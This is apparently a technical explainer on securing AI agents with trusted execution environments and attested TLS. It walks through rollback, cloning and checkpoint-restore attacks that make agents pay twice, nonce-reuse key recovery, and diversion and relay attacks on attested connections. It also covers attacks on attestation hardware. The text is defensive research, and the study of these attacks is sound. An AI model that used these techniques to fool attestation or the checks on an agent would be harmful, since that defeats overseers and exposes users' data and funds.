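With 10-minute tokens, this agent gains nothing by reusing results, because each result has expired by the time the agent needs another token. Reuse helps only if the agent requests several tokens within five minutes, perhaps for different jobs. The 900-second exposure arises only in that case.

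Cutting the limit from 900 seconds to 60 adds 54 checks an hour per machine. At the 14 milliseconds per check implied by Sakurai's measurements, that is less than a second of the verifier's processing time, plus 54 round trips. For 10,000 machines, it is 150 extra checks a second, enough to use about two processor cores. With one-minute tokens, B also has to stop work if the verifier is offline for more than a minute.

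Other delays add to the exposure. If the evidence was already 120 seconds old when the verifier checked it, and the payment service accepts tokens for 30 seconds after they expire to allow for clock drift, the exposure grows from 900 seconds to 1,050.

Short-lived tokens can also weaken the spending limit. A 10-minute job with one-minute tokens needs ten tokens. If the payment service keeps a separate total for each token, B could spend 500 euros ten times. The issuer should put the same job number in every token for the job, and the service should keep one total for that number.

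### Replayed evidence, tokens and requests

An attacker can replay more than evidence, and each kind of replay needs its own defence.

| What the attacker reuses | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The host presents Monday's report on Tuesday. | A nonce in the signed report |
| Token | A thief copies B's token and makes new requests with it. | A token tied to B's key, proof of possession, and a short lifetime |
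| Single request | Someone records B's payment request and sends it again, with its token and proof. | The payment service remembers the proof's unique number and refuses to accept it twice |

None of these defences works if B itself asks to pay the same invoice again. B's second request has a new proof signed with the right key, and it may come from an unmodified program that has lost its record of the first payment.

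### Rollback and cloning

A TEE protects B's memory while B is running, but the host usually controls the disk where B saves its work. B can encrypt and sign what it saves so that the host can't read it or change it undetected, but the host can still give B an old file, which will decrypt correctly.

Suppose B pays invoice 17 and saves a record of the payment. The operator stops B, replaces the saved file with yesterday's copy, and restarts B. B finds no record of the payment and pays the invoice again. This rollback attack doesn't change the launch measurement, which covers B's program but not its saved data.

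In a cloning attack, the operator runs two copies of B at once. *The Forking Way* (2024) explains both attacks with a program whose new state depends on its old state and its latest input. Starting from state s₀, the program should process input i₁ and then i₂:

correct result = f(f(s₀, i₁), i₂)

If the operator rolls the program back to s₀ after the first input and then sends i₂, the program ends in f(s₀, i₂), as though it had never received i₁. With cloning, one copy processes i₁ and the other processes i₂, and neither has a record of what the other did. Two copies of B could each record the whole 500 euros as unspent.

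*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 applications for Intel SGX and found 14 vulnerable to cloning. SGX prevents an operator from copying a running program's protected memory, but the operator can start the same program as many times as the machine's resources allow, and all the copies have the same measurements. Seven of the 14 applications save nothing to disk, so rollback can't affect them. Three others use counters that stop rollback but not cloning. Several of the 14 are databases, where an operator could send two customers to different copies so that neither sees the other's changes.

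B can protect its token by creating a new key pair each time it starts and never saving the private key. A clone then can't use the first B's token. It would have to request its own, and the issuer can refuse to give two running copies tokens for the same job.

#### Reused randomness

Restoring a snapshot of a program's memory can also make it repeat numbers that should be random. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that E2B, a service that runs agents in ordinary cloud sandboxes, lets developers start several sandboxes from one memory snapshot. If the snapshot includes the state of a random number generator, every copy may produce the same numbers.

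This can expose B's private key. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, each signature uses a secret random number k. Suppose B signs messages with hashes h₁ and h₂ using the same k. The two signatures then share a value r and differ in a second value, s₁ or s₂. Anyone who sees both can calculate

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

private key = (s₁ × k − h₁) / r

where the arithmetic is modulo a public number. Some software avoids the problem by deriving k from the message and the private key. B should also get new random data from the processor after every restart or restore, before it creates keys or signs anything.

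#### Agents that pay twice

Rollback can happen even when the host is honest. Many agent frameworks let an agent resume from a saved checkpoint after a failure, and an outsider may be able to cause the failure.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. In their example, an agent sends $500 to Bob and then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt. The service returns a malformed answer that crashes the agent, and the framework restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent then requests the payment again, but the model generates a new reference number, so the bank doesn't recognise the duplicate and pays again. All ten trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment or other action, and none of the ten without one did.

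Wu and colleagues carried out a similar attack on LangGraph, a popular agent framework, and obtained two invoice payments from one approval. To test whether changing the order of the steps would help, they interrupted 96 workflows between an outside action, such as a payment, and the agent's record of it. When the agent acted first, recovery could repeat the action, and this order failed in 90 workflows. When it recorded the action first, recovery could skip an action that had never happened, and this order failed in 93.

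Single-use approvals have a similar weakness. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, rewinds the agent to just after the approval, and reuses the approval to delete another customer's data. In their tests, a service that checked only the approval's signature accepted the reused approval both times, while one that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

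The payment service therefore needs its own record of what it has paid. A should assign each invoice a payment number and put it in the token, where B's model can't change it. The service then stores the number with the result of the payment. If B requests the same payment again, the service returns the first result without paying again.

The number used to detect duplicate requests shouldn't come from the model. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) concludes that identifiers supplied by the model alone don't reliably prevent duplicates. It also warns that comparing the content of requests may block legitimate ones. For example, a supplier could send two separate invoices for 200 euros.

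The service also has to keep the numbers long enough. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a similar check with a default period of 24 hours, so an agent restored from a two-day-old snapshot could still pay twice. Other services ignore these numbers. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) recommends that agents look up whether the first attempt succeeded before repeating it, and ask a person if they can't find out.

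#### Monotonic counters

B can detect some rollbacks itself with a monotonic counter, a number that hardware can increase but never decrease. Each time B saves its work, it increases the counter and stores the new value in the file. If the file contains 41 and the counter reads 42 when B restarts, the file may be old.

A crash can produce the same mismatch, as *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out. If the power fails after B increases the counter to 42 but before it saves the file, the latest file contains 41. B can't distinguish this from an attack. If it refuses to start, an ordinary power cut stops the job. If it accepts the file, its operator can also roll it back by one step without being detected.

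Counters have practical limits too. Intel's SGX counters could be increased at most 20 times a second, according to *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023), and Briongos and colleagues say that SGX programs in the cloud have no hardware counters at all. TPM counters are also slow and wear out fairly quickly, according to *CRISP* (2024). A counter also doesn't prevent cloning, because two copies of a program can load the same up-to-date file.

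Someone with physical access may be able to defeat the counter. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) attacked the counters that protect the saved state of TPMs built into PC processors. On one brand of memory chip, disturbing the power supply revealed the key that authenticates the counter. On AMD systems, a cheap device between the processor and the memory chip could block an increase without the processor detecting it. The team used these attacks to keep resetting the TPM's limit on wrong guesses, which cut the time to find a four-digit Windows PIN from 69 days to 40 hours. They tested PCs, not cloud servers, but B's operator would have the same kind of access to its own machines.

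For the invoice job, the payment service's records are a better safeguard than a counter in B's machine, because B's operator doesn't control them. The service still has to protect those records when it restores its own backups. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token that had already been used became valid again after a snapshot was restored.

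### Attestation during tasks that last hours

Suppose A gives B a six-hour job checking a year's invoices. A report from the fifth hour has a new nonce and a new signature, but it contains the launch measurement the hardware took at the start. *PS-UIE* (2026) notes that this measurement doesn't cover anything the machine has loaded since.

Repeated attestation is therefore useful only for changes that affect the evidence or the verifier's policy.

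| Change during the job | Does a later check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The operator restarts the machine with a different program | Yes, if the launch measurement covers that program |
| A's company withdraws approval of B's version | Yes, at the next check |
| B loads a new tool | Yes, if the runtime recorded it in a register, even if B has since removed the tool |
| Someone alters B's code or model weights in memory | Only if measured software hashes them again while the change is present |
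| An intruder exploits a flaw without changing any measured code | No |
| The operator restores old data or starts a clone | Not from the measurements |
| An invoice contains hidden instructions | No |

*PDRIMA* (2025), a design for Arm TEEs, rehashes running software at set intervals. It covers only the parts that should never change, so it would not cover B's conversation or the account number B is about to pay.

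Hashing at intervals can also miss a short attack. If altered code is present for 30 seconds and the runtime checks at one random moment in every 300-second period, it has about a 10 percent chance of catching the change. An attacker who knows the schedule can restore the original code before each check.

In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) measured how much the interval between pieces of evidence matters when a decision is urgent. They simulated an emergency vehicle asking a roadside computer for a green light, and a real computer with a TPM made the decision. The computer typically took about 0.4 seconds to decide, but its evidence about its own software could be several seconds old. They required the evidence to be no older than the time the vehicle needed to reach the junction. Across 60 combinations of speed,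 distance and evidence age, the system met this limit in 46 with new evidence every two seconds, and in 24 with new evidence every ten seconds.

They also separate refusals for stale evidence from refusals for failed integrity checks. A should do the same, since it can deal with stale evidence by asking B for a new report, while an unapproved measurement needs investigation.

In that experiment, the roadside computer also received the verdict about itself. Nikou and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised computer could ignore or suppress such a verdict, so another machine has to act on it. For the six-hour job, the issuer can do this by requiring new evidence each time B renews its token. With 10-minute tokens, the issuer checks B 36 times, and if B fails a check, it can't get another token.

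The new evidence should contain the same public key as the old evidence. If the key has changed, B has probably restarted, or another copy has taken its place. The issuer should then make sure only one copy is working on the job, and B should compare its saved records with the payment service's before making another payment.

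## Tying the evidence to the connection

A can use repeated checks to confirm that a genuine machine is still running the approved program. A also needs to know that this machine is at the other end of the connection carrying the invoices. Agents usually connect over TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections. Attested TLS combines TLS with attestation to provide both assurances. In 2026 researchers showed that several attested TLS designs, some already in products, don't reliably do this.

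### A certificate and evidence from two machines

When A connects to the outside firm's server, it normally receives a certificate, in which a certificate authority links a domain name to a public key. The server proves that it holds the matching private key. A then knows that it has reached whoever controls the firm's domain, but not what software the server is running. Evidence identifies the software but not the domain.

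Suppose the firm keeps its certificate key on an ordinary web server and runs B in a TEE on another machine behind it. If the web server forwards A's nonce to B's machine, the certificate and the report are both valid, but A's encrypted connection ends at the web server, which can read the invoices.

Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Separate but Together* that if a cloud provider's systems handle the certificate key, the client ends up trusting the provider about the evidence, which attestation was meant to avoid.

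### Before, during or after the handshake

Two computers start a TLS connection with an exchange of messages called the handshake. In TLS 1.3, the current version, it works roughly like this:

1. A's computer picks a secret number x and sends gˣ in a message called ClientHello. The number g is public, and the arithmetic is of a kind that makes it impractical to work out x from gˣ.
2. The server picks a secret number y and sends gʸ in its ServerHello. Each side can now calculate gˣʸ from its own secret and the other side's message. An eavesdropper who has only gˣ and gʸ can't.
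3. The server sends its certificate, then signs all the messages so far with the certificate's private key.
4. Each side sends a Finished message to confirm that they have the same keys. They encrypt their data with application keys, which depend on gˣʸ and on every message up to the server's Finished.

The server proves its identity with a certificate key, which may last for months, and derives the encryption keys from y, a secret it uses for only one connection. Someone who steals only the certificate key can't read the server's existing connections, but can impersonate the server to new clients by choosing a new y and signing the handshake with the stolen key.

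Designs for attested TLS differ mainly in when the server produces its evidence.

| Timing | How it works | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | The server puts existing evidence in its certificate, as in Intel's RA-TLS | Needs no extra messages | The evidence may be old, and an attacker can divert the connection |
| During the handshake | The client sends a nonce in its first message, and the evidence arrives with the certificate | Fresh evidence without an extra round trip | The evidence leaves before the application keys exist |
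| After the handshake | The two sides exchange a nonce and evidence over the finished connection | The evidence can cover the application keys, and the client can ask for it again later | The client has to hold back its data until the check is complete |

### The diversion attack

In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (AsiaCCS 2026), Sardar and colleagues studied RA-TLS and an IETF proposal that adds a nonce to it. In both, the server sends evidence in place of an ordinary certificate and signs the handshake with a temporary key that the evidence covers.

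To divert A's connection and read the invoices, an attacker needs control over where A's traffic goes. The attacker also needs one machine, anywhere, that runs the approved software in a genuine TEE and whose memory the attacker can read, perhaps with added hardware. The attack then goes as follows:

1. A sends its ClientHello, with a nonce, to the outside firm's address. The attacker redirects it to a machine in the attacker's workshop.
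2. The workshop machine replies with its own gʸ. It creates a temporary key pair and gets a report from its chip that covers the nonce and the public key.
3. The machine sends the report and signs the handshake with the temporary private key.
4. A's verifier finds a genuine chip, approved measurements and the right nonce, so A sends the invoices.
5. The attacker reads them from the workshop machine's memory.

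The nonce doesn't stop this attack because the attacker doesn't forge or replay anything. According to slides from the software conference FOSDEM (2026), the problem arises because the client doesn't check an ordinary certificate and the measurements don't include the server's hostname. Sardar and colleagues conclude that one compromised TEE anywhere in the world could break the security of all such connections.

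A can make diversion harder by requiring an ordinary certificate as well. A thief on the network would then also need the outside firm's certificate key. But the firm already has that key, so the certificate doesn't stop the firm from diverting A's connection to another of its machines.

### The relay attack on Cocos AI

Cocos AI is a platform that lets several parties run computations on their combined data inside a confidential virtual machine. Its attested TLS had a flaw, listed as CVE-2026-33697 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI's own response to the finding, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina describe the affected design.

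The attacker must be able to intercept the client's traffic and must obtain a private key from the genuine machine. The messages are:

1. The client picks a 64-byte nonce and puts it in its ClientHello, in a field that normally holds the server's name. The attacker forwards the nonce to the genuine server.
2. The genuine server creates a new signing key pair inside its TEE. It asks the chip for a report containing SHA3-512(public key || nonce), puts the report and the public key in a certificate, and sends the certificate back.
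3. The attacker extracts the new private key from the genuine server.
4. The attacker picks a secret number z, and sends the client gᶻ and the genuine certificate. It signs this handshake with the stolen key.
5. The client recomputes the hash and checks the chip's signature and the measurements. Everything matches, so it finishes the handshake.
6. The client sends its request, encrypted with keys that come from gˣᶻ. The attacker knows z and can read it. The attacker can then send the same request to the genuine server over a separate connection and return the correct answer.

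*CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, says that an attacker could extract the key through physical access, side channels or flaws in how processors run instructions ahead of time. The vulnerability affected Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. Cocos AI redesigned its attested TLS in version 0.7.0, but this did not remove the vulnerability, and there was no patch when the entry appeared on 26 March 2026.

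Because Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection, the attacker has to get it before the client times out. Guessing the key would be quicker if the server's random numbers were poor. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) include this possibility in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, and mention that some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. They don't claim that this exposed a key in any particular product.

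### Seven ways to bind the evidence

The researchers who found the flaw tested whether changing the contents of the evidence would prevent it. They tried seven choices of contents using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) lists the choices and the products that use them. The September draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues updates the entry for Meta.

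| What the evidence covers | Where it was in use |
|---|---|
| The random number in the client's ClientHello | Meta's private AI service, in its earlier design |
| A separate attestation nonce from the client | No product listed |
| An "early exporter", a value calculated from the ClientHello | No product listed |
| The server's public key | No product listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product listed |
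| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, and Meta's updated design |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier version of an IETF draft |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks, because an attacker in the middle can see or calculate every value in the table, including the early exporter in an ordinary new connection. None of the values depends on gˣʸ, the secret that only the two ends of a connection share. Including the server's public key helps only while the matching private key stays secret.

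The random number in the first row doesn't give even that protection. In the model, an attacker can relay it to a genuine machine without stealing a key. Meta's fix for replay relied on this number, so its evidence was fresh but could still be relayed. Miladinovic and colleagues note that Trail of Bits' audit missed the relay attack and used no formal methods.

The analysis defines a successful binding precisely. If a client accepts some evidence on a connection with key k, and a server produced that evidence on a connection with key k′, then k and k′ must be equal. It tests this for three keys:

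- Level 1 is the shared secret gˣʸ.
- Level 2 is the key that encrypts the client's last handshake message.
- Level 3 is the key that encrypts the client's application data, such as A's invoices.

Level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, none of the existing products reached even level 1. The proposed repair achieves level 2. It adds a cryptographic value to the message in which the server signs the handshake, and this value ties the evidence to the handshake. Evidence sent during the handshake probably can't reach level 3, because the application key depends on messages sent after the evidence.

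An attacker who lacks gˣʸ can't calculate the application key either, so level 2 would be a large improvement. But it doesn't cover the server's certificate, which arrives after the messages that determine the level 2 key. The researchers prefer attestation after the handshake for this reason, and because a long connection needs later checks anyway.

Weinhold and colleagues had already published a protocol, TLS+RA, that uses the shared secret. The chip signs

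linking hash = hash(ClientHello || ServerHello || gˣʸ)

and the ClientHello contains the client's nonce. In the relay attack above, the client's connection has the secret gˣᶻ and the genuine server's has a different one, so the hashes don't match. A stolen certificate key doesn't change that. The design also keeps the ordinary certificate, which still identifies the firm if someone forges the evidence. Its main practical cost is that each side has to modify its TLS software.

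### How vendors and the IETF responded

The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor on 7 October 2025. Their later draft records the responses.

| Product or document | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published a security advisory on 23 March 2026 |
| Privasys, which makes software for attested connections | Acknowledged the flaw on 9 and 10 July, and moved to attestation after the handshake on 4 September |
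| Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | The consortium's version was declared vulnerable on 17 July and archived on 22 July |
| IETF draft on attestation in TLS | Its authors withdrew it on 23 July |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Edgeless published an advisory on 29 July |
| Meta's private AI service | No acknowledgement recorded |

In September, Sardar and colleagues wrote that Contrast and Meta's service were still vulnerable. Cocos AI published a plan to add the level 2 repair first and later look into attestation after the handshake.

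The draft also lists 14 entries in vulnerability databases, with severity scores from 6.3 to at least 9 out of 10. These represent fewer than 14 separate protocol flaws, because three entries describe the same relay attack on Cocos AI, and the three with the highest scores concern faults in the code or policies that check evidence. The draft compares the relay attack's score of 7.5 with lower scores for attacks on the chips, and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. That comparison is shaky, because some of the physical attacks on chips have no score and could supply the key that the relay attack needs.

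The charter of the IETF's SEAT working group, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a standard protocol that binds attestation to a TLS 1.3 connection without changing TLS's existing messages or the way it derives keys. The group has to describe its use cases first.

At the group's March 2026 meeting, supporters of attestation during the handshake argued that their draft now met these terms. *Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125*, by Sheffer, Fossati and colleagues, describes how they had replaced a new TLS message with an extension and separated their binding value from TLS's key calculation. Sardar, who co-wrote a competing draft for attestation after the handshake, disagreed that this was enough. According to the minutes, the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, 7 participants said they had read the draft on early attestation and 19 said they had not, which suggests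 that few people were ready to choose.

According to the IETF's list, the group had adopted only the use-case document by late October. Both competing protocols had new versions from September but were still individual proposals. A company that deploys attested TLS in December 2026 therefore has no finished standard to follow. Sardar and colleagues also object that the binding value in the early-attestation draft still doesn't include a shared secret.

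### Does the attacker need too much?

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, accepts the finding but objects to headlines that called confidential computing broken. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software. He writes that the flaw is in one kind of protocol and that the chips still isolate memory and sign genuine reports. Miladinovic and colleagues add that the Cocos AI design is secure as long as the private key never leaves the TEE. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the attack as highly complex and requiring local access.

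They are right about the hardware. A stronger version of their objection is that an attacker who can take a private key from B's memory can probably take the invoices too, and so has little reason to relay anything. At the March meeting, Ionuț Mihalcea, a co-author of the early-attestation draft, asked why the analysis looked only at a leak of that one key. Sardar replied that this is where the attack occurs, and that a key can leak briefly or while someone is installing it on the machine.

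A brief leak matters more the longer the key lasts. If B uses one signing key for a month and the host steals it on the first day, the host can read new connections for the rest of the month from any computer, without accessing B's machine again. The objection is more persuasive for Cocos AI's single-connection keys, because the host would have to repeat the theft for each connection.

A host that controls routing already has part of what it needs for either attack. The table shows what else would help it against a design whose evidence covers a nonce and the server's public key.

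| What the host has besides control of routing | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | Delay or block the connection, but not read it |
| A second intact machine running approved B | Send A to a copy with different saved records |
| A second machine whose memory it can read | Divert the connection and read the invoices |
| The private key that B uses to sign the handshake | Relay the evidence and read the invoices |

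The last two rows would be difficult for a cloud administrator who works remotely, but much less so for the outside firm if its servers are in its own building. The firm can buy a second server of the same model, install the approved software, open the case and attach hardware to the memory without disturbing the machine that serves its other customers. The need for another accepted machine, a real obstacle to a stranger, is therefore a much smaller one to B's host. A could require proof that a trusted organisation manages the particular machine, which Sakurai proposes as a further defence against both attacks.

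Van Lare recommends a different order, in which the verifier first attests each TEE and then gives it a shared secret that the TEEs use to set up their connection. He argues that a diverted connection would fail because the impostor machine could not pass attestation and so would not have the secret. But the workshop machine in the diversion attack does pass attestation, so it would receive the secret unless the verifier also checked who manages it. The verifier should also encrypt the secret to a key in the evidence, as a key broker does.

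### TLSLatch

Gu and colleagues, whose account of a false endpoint that forwards requests came up earlier, worked out in September 2026 what an attacker needs to set one up. They give two sets of conditions, either of which is sufficient:

T and R → attack succeeds

T and B → attack succeeds

T is the ability to pass the client's check of the service's identity, usually by having the service's certificate key. R is access to a running TEE that the client's policy accepts, in a setup that lets the attacker read the request. B (unrelated to agent B) is a copy of the secret that lets the genuine server receive data, and evidence that still applies to it. With that copy, the attacker can use an ordinary computer instead of a TEE.

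The diversion attack meets the first set of conditions, and the relay attack on Cocos AI meets the second. If a client accepts evidence in place of a certificate, the attacker gets T without effort. Some designs use the same key to identify the server and tie the evidence to it, so an attacker who steals that key has both T and B. Gu and colleagues recommend keeping the two secrets separate and limiting how long the second one lasts.

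| Design | Secret that an attacker would have to copy | How long the secret is useful |
|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS with an ordinary certificate | The certificate key, which also identifies the server | Until the operator replaces it |
| Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service | A key held by the protected machine | Until the provider renews it |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | A key that decrypts requests | Until the provider renews it |
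| TLS+RA and TLSLatch | The number y | One connection |

Gu and colleagues don't claim to have found every route to an attack. Their own system, TLSLatch, addresses the second set of conditions. An attacker who has the certificate key and an accepted machine whose memory they can read would still succeed.

#### How it works

TLSLatch runs beside the existing TLS software, so neither the agents nor their TLS libraries need any changes. On A's link to agent B, it would work like this:

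1. A's computer sends its ClientHello. A program on the same computer, called the gate, holds back everything that A tries to send after that.
2. The TLS software in B's TEE picks y and sends gʸ. An observer program in the same virtual machine records gʸ and the local connection that sent it.
3. The observer asks the chip for a report containing a hash of gʸ, the type of arithmetic in use, and a label that marks it as the server's value.
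4. The gate calculates the same hash from the gʸ that A received, and checks the report.
5. If everything matches, the gate releases the held messages and takes no further part in the connection. If not, it drops them. A's TLS software checks the certificate separately in the usual way.

An attacker might send A its own gᶻ instead of gʸ. B's observer won't attest gᶻ, because no connection inside B's machine sent it, and a report about gʸ won't match what A received. If the attacker forwards gʸ unchanged, the check passes, but the attacker can't read the data because it doesn't know y.

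This differs from what Weinhold and colleagues recommend. They say the hash must include the shared secret, because a hash of only public handshake values, such as gʸ, allows a relay attack. TLSLatch avoids the attack by having the observer refuse any value that a caller supplies. Its security therefore depends on the observer and the operating system inside the TEE, and A must include both in its approved measurements. Gu and colleagues prove their result by hand from four stated assumptions, including that this software works correctly. It would be useful to check the design with ProVerif or a similar tool as well, because flaws in the earlier designs went unnoticed for a long time.

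The proof covers only new connections. TLS can also resume an earlier connection or send data in its first message, and A should turn off both features.

#### How fast it is

Gu and colleagues ran the server in a confidential virtual machine on a Hygon processor and tested clients on three operating systems.

| Measurement | Linux | Windows | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a 1 KB request with TLSLatch | 6.09 ms | 13.04 ms | 10.53 ms |
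| Extra time for a 64 MB transfer, compared with ordinary TLS | 4.6% | 1.7% | 0.4% |

For the 1 KB request, TLSLatch added between 2.89 and 5.84 milliseconds to ordinary TLS. The researchers tested TLS+RA only on Linux, where it took almost exactly as long as TLSLatch. The extra time on Linux stayed near 4 milliseconds even when they added 100 milliseconds of network delay, because the chip produces its report during the handshake. When both ends had to attest, a 1 KB exchange took 8.88 milliseconds.

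The rate of new connections is a tighter limit. The chip takes about 3.4 milliseconds to produce each report, so it can produce just under 300 a second, and the server handled 271 requests a second with 64 clients connecting at once. That is ample for A's 10,000 jobs a year but might not be enough for a large provider.

A batch mode checks many connections with one report, which raises the rate to 2,894 requests a second, 94 percent of the rate for ordinary TLS. In this mode, data is sent over each connection before the connection is confirmed. On average, the oldest connection in a batch waited more than four seconds for confirmation. If A used batch mode, it could detect an attack only after the attacker had received the invoices.

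### Exported authenticators

Attestation after the handshake usually relies on a TLS feature called an exporter, which lets the two ends of a connection calculate an extra secret that no one else has. A completes an ordinary handshake and sends a nonce over the new connection. B's TEE returns evidence that covers the nonce and the exporter value, in a message called an exported authenticator. An attacker in the middle has one connection to A and another to B, with different exporter values, so B's evidence fails A's check if the attacker forwards it.

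In *Application-Layer Transport for Exported Authenticators and Attestation*, Reddy and Tschofenig (2026) propose a format for carrying these messages between applications without modifying TLS. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* is the main proposal for what the messages contain.

For the invoice job, the two approaches compare as follows.

| | TLSLatch | Exported authenticators |
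|---|---|---|
| When A learns the result | Before it finishes the handshake | After the handshake, with at least one more exchange of messages |
| What has to change | Both computers run an extra program with access to network traffic | The agents, or a software layer beneath them, have to handle the new messages |
| Checks during a six-hour job | A opens a new connection for each check | A can repeat the check on the same connection |
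| What holds back the invoices | The gate | The agent's own software |

The last row is a weak point for exported authenticators. In *SEAT*, the IETF's minutes of a November 2025 meeting, Paul Wouters asks how to stop an application from using the connection before attestation has succeeded. TLS makes the connection available as soon as the handshake ends, so a careless program could send the token immediately. It is safer to have a small layer open the connection, perform the check and only then hand the connection to the agent. According to IETF slides (2026), discussions in the Confidential Computing Consortium seemed to be moving towards a separate layer of this kind.

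Different devices might answer repeated checks. At the March meeting, Jonathan Hoyland said that his formal analysis had found no link between successive exported authenticators on one connection. Each shows only that the attested device shares a secret with the TLS server. If the server cooperated, B's host could use a clean machine to answer the later checks. A can partly address this by requiring the same TEE-held public key in all of B's evidence, as it should for token renewals anyway.

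Exported authenticators seem the better long-term choice for lengthy jobs, since they need no new connection for each check, but the formal analysis of the proposal was still in progress in March. For short jobs such as the 10-minute one, A can use TLSLatch or TLS+RA to get the result of the check before any data leaves, without relying on an agent's good behaviour to hold the data back.

### When an ordinary program calls the TEE

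Relay can also happen inside B's system. With older TEEs such as Intel SGX, B might keep its payment code in a protected enclave and run the rest of the agent as an ordinary program that calls the enclave. The enclave's evidence doesn't cover that program, so it stays valid even if the host replaces the program with one that requests the wrong payments.

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) extends RA-TLS to cover the calling program. A background program hashes the caller's code, and a TPM signs a record of how the machine started. A dishonest caller could still forward the request to a clean machine and return that machine's evidence as its own.

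To prevent this, the background program also has an enclave, which encrypts the verifier's nonce with a key derived from the chip. The payment enclave derives its own key, encrypts the same nonce and compares the results. The two keys match only if both enclaves are on the same machine and the same developer signed them, so an answer from the clean machine fails.

Sasaki and colleagues used Tamarin to verify that the protocol resists replay, forgery and this kind of relay. But their model assumes that the TLS connection to the verifier is secure, so the result doesn't rule out an attacker diverting that connection. They also assume that an attacker can't alter the operating system's kernel after startup or move the TPM to another machine. These assumptions are reasonable for an outside hacker, but not for a host with physical access. If A is worried about the outside firm itself, it would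 do better to have all of B run inside a confidential virtual machine.

### Links that pass through a gateway

Agents often connect through a gateway that balances load or tracks usage. Some gateways forward encrypted traffic without decrypting it, which is called TLS passthrough. A's TLS connection then ends inside B's TEE, and TLSLatch, TLS+RA and exported authenticators can all work.

Other gateways decrypt A's traffic and open a second TLS connection to B. The two connections have different shared secrets, so evidence that B ties to the second fails A's check. A should reject it, because the gateway can read the invoices. An engineer might remove the shared secret from the check to get the system working, but that would bring back the relay attack.

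If the gateway has to decrypt, it is safer to run it in a TEE and have it provide its own evidence, as in the *C8s* design. A then has to approve the gateway's code as well as B's, and the gateway has to check B's evidence before passing anything on. *C8s* can also hide who is asking by putting a relay in front of the gateway, so the gateway sees only the relay's network address. The relay sees the client's address but can't read the request.

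Alternatively, A can encrypt the invoices to a key that B's evidence covers and send the result through the gateway. The gateway can still direct the traffic but can't read the invoices. Alibaba Cloud's service protects requests in a similar way. In tests by Gu and colleagues, that service was faster than TLSLatch for 1 KB requests because it reused a key it had already set up. For 64 MB transfers, TLSLatch took 44 to 82 percent less time because it doesn't encrypt the data twice. A few scanned invoices are small enough that A would hardly notice the difference. B should create a new key for each job, so that a stolen key exposes only that job's invoices.

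For the invoice job, A should ask the outside firm for TLS passthrough. A should send nothing confidential until it has verified both the firm's ordinary certificate and evidence tied to either the connection's shared secret or a gʸ that B's TEE created. If the firm can't offer passthrough, A should encrypt the invoices to B's attested key.

B's link to the payment service also needs passthrough, because B's DPoP proof doesn't protect the account number. If a gateway has to decrypt traffic on that link, B should sign the account number and the amount with the key in its token, and the payment service should refuse any request without that signature.

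## Stolen attestation keys and substituted machines

All of these checks rely on the chip to keep its attestation key secret and to sign only true measurements. Since September 2025, researchers have shown that an attacker can defeat both protections on current servers, in one case with $159 of parts. A can't detect this from the signature, so it also needs to know where B's machine is and who has physical access to it.

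### False reports with valid signatures

A verifier can confirm that a certified attestation key signed a report, but not how the key came to sign it. B's operator could extract the key and use it to spoof reports. The operator could also leave the key in place and replace the measurement stored on the machine with the approved one, so that the machine signs the approved measurement while running an altered B.

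Other attacks leave the report true. The machine really is running the approved B, but the operator can read or change B's memory anyway.

### Equal data, equal ciphertext

Server TEEs encrypt memory with a function of this form:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

As long as the key doesn't change, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Sakurai calls this deterministic encryption a major root cause of two of the attacks below, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

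Suppose B stores its decision on each invoice at one address, as either "pay" or "reject", with nothing else in the same encrypted block. Someone who records the ciphertext there for 50 invoices will see only two values. If they learn from a bank statement that B paid one of those invoices, they can work out all 50 decisions without decrypting anything.

The same method can expose an attestation key, because anyone who learns the secret number k used to make a signature can calculate the private key. To save time, signing software splits k into small pieces and looks each one up in a table of precomputed values. An observer who has recorded the ciphertext of every table entry can see which entries the software reads and work out k from them. Chuang, Seto and colleagues needed only one signing operation to do this in *TEE.fail*.

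Intel's older SGX for PCs didn't have this weakness, because it also mixed in a value that changed with every write. But it could encrypt only 512 MB of memory, and Intel wanted up to 1 TB on servers, so the server version left that value out. The server designs also don't check that memory is current, so if an attacker puts old ciphertext back, the processor decrypts it normally.

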